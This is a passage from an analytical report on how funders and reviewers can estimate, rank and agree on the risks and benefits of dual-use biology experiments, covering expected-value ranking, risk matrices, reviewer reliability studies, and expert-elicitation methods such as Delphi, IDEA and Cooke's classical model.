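Averaging the experts' answers can hide how much the result depends on a few of them. If nine experts out of ten think misuse is impossible and the tenth gives it a 10% chance, the average is the 1% used above. Nine would calculate a net loss of 30,000 lives and the tenth a loss of about a million, so the average loss of 130,000 matches no expert's estimate.

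Jeyapragasan reports wide confidence intervals for many inputs, attributes them to a lack of expert consensus, and presents the results as exploratory estimates to guide later work. The thesis supervisor, Kevin Esvelt, had already argued publicly against this kind of research. His position does not make the result wrong, but whoever builds a model chooses which routes to benefit and harm to include, even if they survey outside experts about the inputs. A model built jointly with supporters of the research would be a stronger test.

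Other analysts have attributed a smaller share of the harm to misuse. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts from Gryphon's work, which it interprets as giving a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in US research on potential pandemic pathogens causes a global pandemic. It doubles this because Gryphon judged misuse about as serious as accidents, then multiplies by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. Multiplying this by the 4 million to 80 million deaths that Gryphon's analysis suggested for laboratory outbreaks of unmodified influenza gives 640 to 640,000 expected deaths a year.

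The doubling is the weakest step because Gryphon did not estimate how often attacks would happen, and making misuse a fixed multiple of accidents implies that better protective equipment would also deter attackers. The thousandfold range is also wider than it needs to be, because each end combines two extreme values. If the errors in the probability and the death toll are independent and both ranges have the same confidence level, the combined range should span a factor of about 140.

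### Three ways to rank

Analysts can put experiments in order by net expected value, or by the benefit per unit of risk. They can also leave them partly unordered and only remove any experiment that another one beats on both benefit and harm. Three invented experiments show how the results can differ:

| Experiment | Expected benefit (lives) | Expected harm (lives) | Net | Lives saved per life lost |
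|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission study | 10,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2.5 |
| Vaccine study | 3,000 | 100 | 2,900 | 30 |
| Drug study | 2,500 | 500 | 2,000 | 5 |

Ranking by net value puts the transmission study first and the drug study last, while ranking by benefit per unit of risk puts the vaccine study first and the transmission study last. The vaccine study has a higher expected benefit and a lower expected risk than the drug study, so the third method removes the drug study and leaves the other two unranked.

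Net value is the natural rule if a life lost counts the same as a life saved and running one experiment doesn't prevent another. But many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, or would give extra weight to the worst outcomes. If harm counts more than about 1.8 times as much as benefit, the vaccine study ranks above the transmission study. No such weight could put the drug study above the vaccine study.

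Ranking by benefit per unit of risk makes sense when the main constraint is the total risk that the public will accept. Forty vaccine studies like the one in the table would together carry the same expected harm as the transmission study, but save 120,000 lives instead of 10,000. The rule can fail when there are only a few large experiments to choose from. A funder with a limit of 4,000 expected deaths who chose studies in order of this ratio would pick the vaccine and drug studies, for a net gain of 4,900 lives. Adding the transmission study would then exceed the limit, even though that study alone would have a net gain of 6,000.

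Ratios have two other faults. They can rank trivial experiments too highly, since one that saves a single life with an expected harm of 0.001 deaths scores 1,000 and would top the list. They also depend on whether an effect is counted as a benefit or as a reduction in harm. If laboratories also learned a safer procedure from the vaccine study that prevented 50 deaths, the ratio would rise from 30 to 30.5 if those deaths were counted as a benefit, but to 60 if they were counted as a reduction in harm. The net value would be 2,950 either way.

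Removing any experiment that has less benefit and more harm than another requires the fewest assumptions. Reviewers compare benefits only with benefits and harms only with harms, so they don't need common units, which are hard to agree on. Bowman, Husbands and colleagues point out in *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Advances in Science and Technology* that converting benefits into money or years of healthy life requires assumptions about their weights, and that the total may not show what analysts included or who receives the benefits.

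This approach often leaves most experiments unranked, because the riskier ones tend to have higher expected benefits. Ranking below another experiment is also a reason to reject one only when the two are alternatives. If the vaccine and drug studies serve different purposes and the funder can afford both, the drug study is still worth 2,000 lives. If both aim to protect people from the same virus, and either would make the other unnecessary, the funder should drop the drug study.

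A sensible approach is to first remove any experiment that has a substitute with higher expected benefit and lower expected risk, then rank the rest by expected benefit minus expected harm, and then check whether the ranking changes when harm is given more weight. If there is a fixed limit on total risk, benefit per unit of risk also matters. Ranking first by any of these methods doesn't show that an experiment is worth doing, because every experiment on the list may do more harm than good.

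### How certain an order can be

When estimates span several orders of magnitude, a ranking may look meaningless. Sometimes it is still quite reliable. Take two invented experiments with these estimates of expected deaths:

- **Experiment A:** a median of 10, with a 90% range from 0.1 to 1,000
- **Experiment B:** a median of 100, with a 90% range from 1 to 10,000

Both estimates are lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The ranges overlap for most of their length. The chance that B is the riskier depends on whether the errors in the two estimates are related:

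P(B is riskier) = Φ(1 / (s × √(2 × (1 − r))))

The 1 is the gap between the medians, in powers of ten, and s is the standard deviation of each estimate on the same scale. Each 90% range extends two powers of ten on either side of the median, and 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its middle, so s is 2 / 1.645, or about 1.22. The correlation between the errors is r, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

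| Correlation between the errors | Chance that B is riskier |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 72% |
| 0.5 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 97% |

At a correlation of 0.9, an analyst can be almost sure that B is riskier without knowing either number to within a factor of 100. Correlations this high are plausible for similar experiments. If both involve influenza in the same kind of laboratory, the analyst will probably use the same infection rate, chance of spread and death toll for each. An error in any of these changes both estimates by the same factor. Gryphon relied on this when it compared modified viruses with unmodified ones.

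To estimate how certain a ranking is, analysts can simulate all the experiments together. In each run, they draw one value for every input the experiments share, such as the death toll, and separate values for the inputs that differ. They then count how often each experiment ranks above the others. If they simulate each experiment separately and then compare the ranges, they ignore the correlation from the shared inputs and will think the ranking is less certain than it is.

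Errors in the inputs can change a ranking when the experiments could cause harm in different ways, because their risk estimates then have few inputs in common. An error in the laboratory infection rate, for instance, affects the estimate for an experiment whose main danger is an accident, but hardly affects the estimate for one whose main danger is that someone copies the published method. Benefits are a particular problem, because two studies may share an infection rate while their results might help in unrelated ways.

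A shared error can also reverse a ranking by net value. If laboratory infections are twice as common as assumed, the expected harm of all three invented studies in the earlier table doubles. The transmission study's net value falls from 6,000 to 2,000 lives and the vaccine study's from 2,900 to 2,800, so the vaccine study moves into first place. The order by benefit per unit of risk stays the same, because every ratio halves. An error in the death toll changes neither order if the toll multiplies benefits and harms alike.

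The width of a range also affects the ranking. The mean of a lognormal estimate is higher than its median, and for A and B it is about 50 times as high, or roughly 500 and 5,000 deaths. About 88% of A's mean comes from the worst 5% of possibilities. Suppose analysts understand a third experiment, C, better than A, and give it a median of 30 deaths and a 90% range from 3 to 300. If the errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance that C is riskier than A. But C's mean is about 80 deaths, less than a sixth of A's. A reviewer would therefore reject C first if comparing medians, but A first if comparing expected harm.

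Expected harm is the better guide because the review exists to guard against rare bad cases. But it makes experiment A's rank depend on the top of its range, where the evidence is weakest. A ranking should therefore show both the expected harm and the chance that each experiment is worse than the next one on the list.

Experts can sometimes agree on a ranking without using numbers. In August 2019, Bowman and colleagues held a workshop in Geneva during meetings on the treaty that bans biological weapons. Almost 30 participants from 17 countries and three international organisations split into groups and assessed two invented cases. One involved altering the properties of a virus, and the other involved engineering microbiomes, which are communities of microbes such as those in the gut.

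The groups used two sets of criteria. The US National Academies developed one to judge how usable a technology is, how usable it would be as a weapon, what an attacker would need, and what could reduce the harm. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, devised the other, which also covers how well governments could control the technology. The groups were more concerned about the virus than about the microbiomes under both sets of criteria.

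The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Two cases can be ranked in only two ways, and most experts would probably have worried more about the virus without any criteria. The same groups could also use both sets, so their second answer was not independent of their first. The discussions may have been more informative than the result. Participants whose assessments differed found that they had read a criterion differently or had pictured different laboratories, such as a well-funded one and a poorly funded one. A survey that collected only their final ratings would have recorded these misunderstandings as disagreements about risk.

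### Scores and risk matrices

Many reviewers use scores because they have no probabilities. *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*, published in 2026 by the US research organisation RAND, sets out a method for scoring the risk of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses. RAND's related *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* covers software, such as AI tools that design proteins or predict how viruses will mutate, rather than experiments. Of 57 such tools, 13 got a "Red" rating. Officials can use these ratings to decide which tools to examine first, but not to estimate how many more deaths to expect from a "Red" tool than from the others.

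Other systems score probability and impact separately and combine them in a grid, or risk matrix. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra et al., 2025) proposes one for RAND's own research on information hazards, the harms that can follow from spreading true information. Reviewers score each project from one to five for probability and for impact, and the matrix puts it in one of four categories: no risk, some risk, major risk or critical risk. Low-risk projects can go ahead without restrictions. Researchers on riskier projects may have to leave methods or data out of their publications or, in rare cases, stop the work. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses a similar matrix in *Biosecurity Risk Assessment in the Life Sciences* (2023) to judge how a hostile state might misuse tiny particles designed to deliver drugs inside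 the body.

A common way to combine two scores is to multiply them. This can give the wrong order, because the scores are ordinal: a 4 is more than a 2, but it need not be twice as much. Consider a pair of invented scales:

| Score | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million |
| 5 | 1 in 100 | 1 billion |

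Multiplying the scores gives 12 points to an experiment that scores 4 for probability and 3 for deaths, and 10 points to one that scores 2 and 5. But the expected harm of the first is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths, and that of the second is 0.00001 × 1,000,000,000 = 10,000 deaths. The second experiment is a hundred times as dangerous, despite its lower score. Multiplying scores causes the worst errors for the unlikely but enormous disasters that reviewers of this research most want to catch.

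The product also depends on how the categories are numbered, which is arbitrary. On a scale from 1 to 5, an experiment with scores of 5 and 1 has a product of 5 and ranks above one with scores of 2 and 2, which has a product of 4. Numbering the same categories from 0 to 4 would change the scores to 4 and 0 for the first experiment and 1 and 1 for the second. The products would then be 0 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

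Multiplying scores also compresses the differences between experiments. The products range from 1 to 25, while expected harm on these scales ranges from 0.00001 to 10 million deaths, a trillionfold difference. Sorting the products into four categories compresses them further, so two experiments in the same category can have very different expected harms.

If each step on a scale stands for a fixed multiple, the scores behave like logarithms, and reviewers should add them. On these scales, one step in probability is a factor of 10 and one step in deaths a factor of 100, so the deaths score counts double:

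Expected deaths = 10^(probability score + 2 × deaths score − 8)

The experiment with scores of 4 and 3 gets 10^2, or 100 deaths, and the one with 2 and 5 gets 10^4, or 10,000, which matches the direct calculation. The formula works only because each category has a number attached. If the categories are just words such as "low" and "severe", reviewers cannot know how much to weight each score.

The choice of categories can also hide important differences. Atanda and colleagues adapted their scale from US intelligence standards, in which the lowest category, "almost no chance", covers probabilities of 1% to 5%. A scale that kept those ranges would give the same lowest score to both a one in a thousand and a one in a million chance of a pandemic, though the expected harm differs by a factor of a thousand.

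Scores are still useful because reviewers can assign them quickly, and Bowman and colleagues warn that numerical methods can create unjustified confidence when data are poor. The safest way to use ordinal scores is to compare them without doing arithmetic on them. If one project scores higher than an alternative on benefit and lower on the risks of both accident and misuse, reviewers can prefer it. If it scores higher on both benefit and risk, they need at least a rough estimate of how large each difference is.

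## How far expert reviewers agree

A funder that follows a ranking from one group of experts is partly relying on luck if a second group would rank the same experiments differently. Researchers have rarely checked whether experts agree about risky biology. Two studies had several experts judge the same work, and there is a much larger literature on reviewers of ordinary grant proposals.

### Four student projects

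In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 49 students and 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research to assess real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms.

| Project | Aim | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Insect vectors | Protect crops from bacterial infections | The same approach might spread something harmful |
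| Non-canonical amino acids | Widen the range of proteins that scientists can design | Someone might design new toxins |
| Immune escape | Make a fungus better at killing cockroaches | The methods might strengthen other pathogens |
| Psilocybin | Make a possible mental health drug cheaper to study | The drug is illegal in many countries, and someone might steal it |

US policy did not require a formal review of any of these projects, but experts in a pilot survey had found them worrying enough to deserve one. For each project, reviewers read four to eight pages of background and answered questions about how likely and how serious misuse would be. They then rated the overall risk from 1 to 5 and considered eight safeguards, which ranged from extra training to stopping the project. Most people assessed only some of the projects, so each project had 8 to 11 expert reviewers.

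The experts' ratings of two of the projects covered four of the five points on the scale. When the experts' and students' ratings were combined, the means of three projects were statistically indistinguishable, and only the immune escape project differed, at roughly one point lower. But experts gave the psilocybin project a mean of 1.80, close to their 1.60 for immune escape, while students gave it 3.50. The experts' mean across all four projects was 2.32, so their ratings of the other two must have averaged nearly 3. The experts alone may have seen two safer projects and two riskier ones, but about ten ratings per project are too few to be sure.

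The experts also disagreed about safeguards. Two experts who had assessed the same project agreed on whether to recommend a given safeguard 60% of the time on average, which is hardly better than chance. Experts recommended an average of 2.43 of the eight safeguards per project, or about 30%, and two people who each picked 30% at random would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. Experts agreed 81% of the time on whether to modify or stop a project, largely because few wanted to do either, and 53% of the time on the other six safeguards.

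Two of the eight experts who judged the insect project would have stopped it, as would one of eight for the psilocybin project. US institutions must review such research in groups of at least five. Greene and colleagues calculated how often a group of five, drawn at random from experts like these, would include nobody who wanted to stop the project:

- Insect vectors: (6/8)^5 = 24%
- Psilocybin: (7/8)^5 = 51%

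A group that starts out in agreement tends to become more certain as it talks, so an objection missing at the start is unlikely to come up later. The same figures imply that about one in ten groups of five would vote to stop the insect project if no one changed their mind.

Students rated the projects as riskier than experts did and recommended more safeguards:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
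| Mean risk rating (1 to 5) | 2.32 | 2.93 |
| Mean benefit rating (1 to 5) | 2.50 | 3.03 |
| Safeguards recommended per project | 2.43 | 3.61 |

The gap in benefit ratings could be due to chance. Greene and colleagues suggest that experts have seen promising projects fail more often, and so expect less benefit and less harm from each project. But the experts agreed with each other no more than the students did. Experts' estimates of the share of synthetic biology that could count as dual-use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

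The study probably overstates disagreement in real reviews. Its participants worked alone and could not ask the researchers questions, and several said they lacked information. The projects were also borderline cases, because the competition bans the most dangerous work and the pilot survey had removed the least worrying projects. However, the analysis reduced four possible answers about each safeguard to two, which may have hidden some disagreement. The samples were too small to reliably detect differences of less than about 0.9 points between experts and students. All the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe, and they answered in 2021, before the US government revised its policy on such research.

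### Twenty-two virus papers

In May 2025, a White House order barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order covers research that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks at least one of seven listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. In *Discerning dangerous gain of function* (2026), Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues tested whether experts could apply this list consistently. They gave 22 papers on modified viruses to three professionals, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology.

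The three reviewers agreed that nine papers described dangerous gain-of-function research and that six did not. They split on the other seven, with a majority calling four of them dangerous. On average, two reviewers agreed on 79% of the papers, compared with the 51% expected if they had answered at random in the same proportions.

That is much better than the agreement about safeguards in the iGEM study, but the reviewers did not work independently. The most experienced reviewer wrote an assessment first, and the other two then said whether they agreed, which probably made agreement more likely. One paper also seems to appear twice in the published list, once with a unanimous vote and once with a split vote.

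The reviewers' comments on the cases where they disagreed suggest that they read the criteria differently. In one experiment, the researchers seem to have expected a virus that was better at suppressing the immune system, but did not get one. Reviewers would call this dangerous if they judged the plan, but not if they judged the result. In another, researchers added genes from a virulent strain to a harmless one. The product could be more dangerous than the harmless strain but no more dangerous than the virulent one, so a reviewer's answer depends on which strain they compare it with.

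Godbold and colleagues also counted how often the term "gain of function" refers to research of this kind. They found 20,099 papers with the term in the title or abstract. Nearly three quarters of these concerned human genes and did not mention a microbe. After screening, 145 papers appeared to be about dangerous research, but 59 of them were reviews or commentaries and 47 were experiments on drug resistance. Only 15 of the remaining 39 met the criteria, or about one in 1,300 of the papers that used the term.

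The figure of 15 leaves out the drug resistance studies, although resistance to treatment is one of the seven outcomes, and the screening may have missed other papers. Researchers who do such work also rarely use the term "gain of function". Godbold and colleagues collected 62 papers in which researchers gave a microbe a disease-related ability from another species. Most met the criteria, but only 12 used the term in the title or abstract. A funder that searched for the term to find experiments to rank would get thousands of harmless studies and miss most of the relevant ones.

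### Reviewers of ordinary grants

Low agreement is normal in science funding. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed reviews from four Norwegian funders, starting from a set of 134,991. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the proposals and not from the reviewers or chance. For a single reviewer it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging several reviewers' scores raises it:

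Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer and k is the number of reviewers. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per proposal, but they had about four.

Specialists in a proposal's subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they noticed more points to argue about or because funders sent them the most complex proposals.

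Discussion can produce agreement that another group would not share. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 scientists with experience of reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health, divided them into four panels, and had the panels assess applications from the same pool of 25. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give the results on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

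| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Individual reviewers before discussion | 0.08 |
| Members of the same panel after discussion | 0.67 |
| Different panels after discussion | −0.05 |

These panels agreed with each other no better than chance, although someone who watched only one of them would have thought that its members had worked out which applications were best. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* describes the same pattern in several earlier studies, where discussion increased agreement within groups but did not increase agreement between parallel groups, and often reduced it.

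Reviewers agree more when the proposals differ more in quality. Several of the studies that found very low reliability used only strong applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that seven earlier studies found reliabilities from 0 to 0.50 for averaged scores, while an analysis of the full range of applications found about 0.6. Reviewers are also better at recognising weak proposals than at picking the best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the top ones.

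*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports an exception: reviewers for these European Union research grants agreed closely even before they met. This may be partly because most of the proposals were good and got high scores. But close scores do not guarantee a reliable ranking. Of the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores had the lowest reliability, because its proposals all got similar scores.

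### Four sources of disagreement

Reviewers can disagree about facts, definitions, values or how to use the scale.

Reviewers of a risky experiment may disagree about facts, such as whether it will work, who could misuse the result, or how well a safeguard performs. Discussion helps most when one reviewer knows something the others don't. Greene and colleagues recommend giving every reviewer the same background, such as how often similar projects succeed, what safeguards cost, and roughly how many people have the skills to misuse a technique. They also recommend that reviewers describe the specific harm they foresee and how it would happen, so that others can check the reasoning. But if nobody knows the answer, as with the chance of a deliberate attack, discussion may only lead people to adopt the most confident member's guess. Greene and colleagues therefore want reviewers to form a view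 in private and then share it in full before any debate. Formal elicitation methods such as the IDEA protocol also begin with private estimates.

The experts and students may have disagreed about the psilocybin project because only some of them counted illegal drug production as a dual-use risk. The split votes on virus papers seem to have a similar cause. A sentence in the instructions could settle what counts, with much less effort than a debate. The funder or the government has to write that sentence, because if each panel chose its own definition, its members would agree with each other but still differ from other panels. Greene and colleagues would also make standing rules out of points on which reviewers nearly all agree. For example, more than 80% of reviewers wanted better security for the psilocybin project, so tighter security could be the default for work on psychoactive drugs.

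Two reviewers can accept the same probability of an accident and still disagree about whether it is too high, because their values differ. Discussion can reveal this difference but gives neither reviewer a reason to change position. In *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, Casadevall, Imperiale and colleagues (2023) describe a workshop of scientists with varied opinions on this research. The participants concluded, among other things, that research on infectious agents is necessary and that the worrying kind is a very small part of biology. People can accept both conclusions and still disagree about whether to allow a particular experiment.

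Greene and colleagues suggest that the government set one cautious limit on risk for everyone, as the US nuclear regulator does for power plants, though they admit that misuse is much harder to model than a reactor accident. They also point out that agreement matters less when safeguards are cheap, since a panel can require them without settling how large the risk is. The simplest way to deal with values in a ranking is to ask reviewers only for the probability and size of harms, and let officials who answer to the public decide how much risk is acceptable.

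**Use of the scale.** The National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications from 1 to 9 and labels each number, but does not define the difference between "exceptional" and "outstanding". Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that one of the researchers who studied NIH reviewers said each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score. Panels deal with this by discussing what the numbers mean. Pier and colleagues found that these discussions played a large part in how scores varied, which helps to explain why scores moved closer together within each panel but further apart between panels.

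Giving reviewers the same training can reduce disagreement. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) showed a short video about the rating scale to some of 75 public health professors. Those who watched it scored more accurately and agreed more than those who did not. Adjusting scores afterwards for strict and lenient reviewers achieves much less. In the Norwegian data, it would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%, because most reviewers reacted differently to particular proposals rather than being consistently harsh or generous. Asking reviewers for a probability or a number of deaths avoids vague words, though people also differ in how they state small probabilities.

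### Rankings by a small panel

The grant studies allow a rough estimate of how far to trust one panel's ranking. Suppose that one reviewer's scores have a reliability of 0.2, near the low end of the Norwegian range, and that each panel averages its members' independent scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that two separate panels put a random pair of projects in the same order is:

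Chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(R) / π

R is the reliability of the panel's average, from the earlier formula.

| Reviewers on each panel | Reliability of the average | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 12 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 81% |

If a second panel ranked the same projects as a panel of five, it would reverse the order of nearly a third of the pairs. Chance would reverse half, so the first panel's ranking contains real information. Most of the reversals would be between projects with similar scores, and projects far apart on the list would seldom change places.

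Risk rankings could be more reliable than this if the experiments differ widely. Expected harm can vary by a factor of a million, and almost any panel would rate an experiment that makes a pandemic virus deadlier as riskier than one on a harmless soil bacterium. The iGEM projects were hard to separate partly because the researchers had chosen borderline cases, which are also the cases for which a funder most needs a panel.

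A small panel can therefore sort experiments into a few broad groups more reliably than it can rank them individually. Funders should also avoid merging raw scores from different panels, because a 3 from one panel may mean the same as a 4 from another. Hesselberg and colleagues note that the most direct test of a panel is to send the same proposals to a second one, which is usually too expensive to do for every proposal. A funder could do this for a sample of proposals and for every experiment near the cut-off. Funders should keep reviewers' scores from before their discussion, since a single reviewer who wanted to stop a project may hold a view that a quarter of experts share.

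## Eliciting and pooling expert judgements

Discussion can bring a panel's members into agreement while moving their judgements further from those of other panels. Structured expert elicitation tries to let experts share evidence and clear up misunderstandings without pressing them to agree. Organisers collect estimates privately, show everyone the results, let the experts revise their estimates, and combine the final ones with a formula.

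Combining estimates helps because individual errors partly cancel out:

Squared error of the average = average squared error of the experts − variance of their estimates

Suppose three experts predict how many infections laboratories will report next year. They say 20, 40 and 90, and the true number turns out to be 60. Their average estimate is 50, which is closer to the true number than any of the three and has a squared error of 100. The experts' own squared errors are 1,600, 400 and 900, which average 967. The difference, 867, is the variance of their estimates. Because variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average estimate can never exceed the experts' average squared error.

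Averaging doesn't remove errors that experts share. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, the standard deviation of the error in the average of n experts is √(r + (1 − r) / n) times that of a single expert. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten experts reduces the standard deviation to 74% of a single expert's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 71%. An organiser who already has ten experts therefore gains more by finding people with different backgrounds than by adding hundreds of similar ones.

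### The Delphi method

Between the anonymous rounds of a Delphi study, the organisers share the experts' reasons as well as their answers. Because nobody knows who said what, a senior scientist has less influence and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method to compare 24 kinds of AI risk. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and ran three rounds in 2025:

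1. **September:** Experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings.
2. **October:** They saw charts of the group's ratings and the anonymous explanations, and could revise their answers.
3. **November:** They did the same with the results of the second round.

All three rounds were completed by 214 people. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. To rate severity, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. These five risks had the highest mean severity if governments and companies took no new precautions:

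| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. When they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

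The study is better at identifying a group of serious risks than at ordering them. The five risks' mean severities differ by only 0.05 points, and partly different sets of experts rated them. The order also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns.

The probabilities are hard to take literally. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts for the combined probability. Asking for it would have been an easy way to check whether their separate answers were consistent. The definition of catastrophe may also have raised the estimates. It equates a loss of $100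 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, so an expert thinking of financial losses might give a much higher probability than one thinking of deaths.

Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus only on two other sets of questions, about how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. Consensus required at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. Experts reached it in 81% of cases where the median was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". The rule explains part of this difference. On the five-point scale, the median can be 5 ("extremely") only if at least half the experts chose 5, which is close to the required 60%, but it can be 3 ("moderately") even if hardly anyone chose 3.

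Agreement after several rounds doesn't show that the answers are right, since people may simply move towards the middle. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) says that the accuracy of Delphi studies is hard to evaluate because organisers run them so differently. It cites a review of a long-term study of the health sector, which found that the study's predictions were accurate for 14 of 18 issues. That is a good record, but it doesn't show how many a single round of questions would have got right.

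### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol adds discussion to the Delphi method. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe how it works:

1. **Recruit a varied group.** In many fields, experience and reputation do not predict who will make good estimates.
2. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. This format reduces overconfidence.
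3. **Discuss.** The experts see how their estimates compare, question each other's evidence, and settle what the question means. They do not have to agree on a number.
4. **Estimate again.** Each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
5. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

To test the protocol, Hemming and colleagues randomly divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups. Working remotely, the groups estimated 14 future quantities for Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as turtle strandings and the number of days the water would be above 28°C. The pooled estimates proved more accurate than individual ones in almost every comparison. The second round improved both individual and group estimates, partly because the discussion had removed ambiguities in the questions.

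That benefit should carry over to reviews of risky experiments, where reviewers often disagree because they interpret a criterion differently. The gain in accuracy may not carry over, because agencies regularly measured conditions on the reef, whereas reviewers have no past data on a virus that doesn't exist yet. Other evidence for the protocol also comes from questions that researchers could check fairly soon. Kemp and colleagues report that it did well against prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* reports that it helped people predict which published findings would replicate.

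The World Health Organization used the protocol in its 2021 exercise on dual-use concerns. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, experts from a range of disciplines looked for scientific and technological developments that could cause concern over the next two decades, and identified 15 priorities. Scores for one of these, the lack of a global framework for dual-use research, reportedly ranged from 1 to 99.

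Such a range reflects only the two most extreme scores, so it doesn't show that the whole group disagreed. It would be the same if everyone else had given a score near 70 or if the group had split into two camps. Experts can also interpret a single score for both impact and plausibility differently. Even if they agreed on every fact, one expert could give a high score for plausibility because the framework was already missing, while another could give a low score because a framework would change little. Separate scores for plausibility and impact would show this difference, and the range of the middle half of the scores would show whether the extremes were typical.

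### Cooke's classical model

A plain average gives every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* explains that the test consists of calibration questions, which are closely related to the real questions but have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. For laboratory accidents, a calibration question might ask how many infections a group of laboratories reported in a particular year.

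For every question, experts usually give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert's 5th percentile is a number that they think the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below. The organisers then calculate two scores from the test:

- **Statistical accuracy** measures how well the percentiles match the true answers. Over many questions, 5% of the answers should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and 50th, 45% between the 50th and 95th, and 5% above the 95th. The score is the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would do at least this badly by chance.
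- **Informativeness** is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Take two invented experts who answer ten calibration questions:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 0 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and 50th | 5 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and 95th | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 1 | 3 |
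| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.0036 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Expert B is twice as informative, which *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* calls a very noticeable difference. But six of the ten answers fall outside B's ranges, so B has almost no influence. Organisers may also exclude experts whose statistical accuracy is below a threshold. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a study for the World Health Organization, chose the thresholds that gave the best combined result.

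A fair test of the model must calculate the weights from some calibration questions and check them on others. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise"* describes an analysis that did this for 62 studies, trying every way of splitting the questions, and in which performance weights did better overall than equal weights. This is good evidence that the calibration questions identify a lasting skill, though the analysis scored the results with the model's own combination of accuracy and informativeness. The weights can also make a panel depend almost entirely on one person, as in the invented example.

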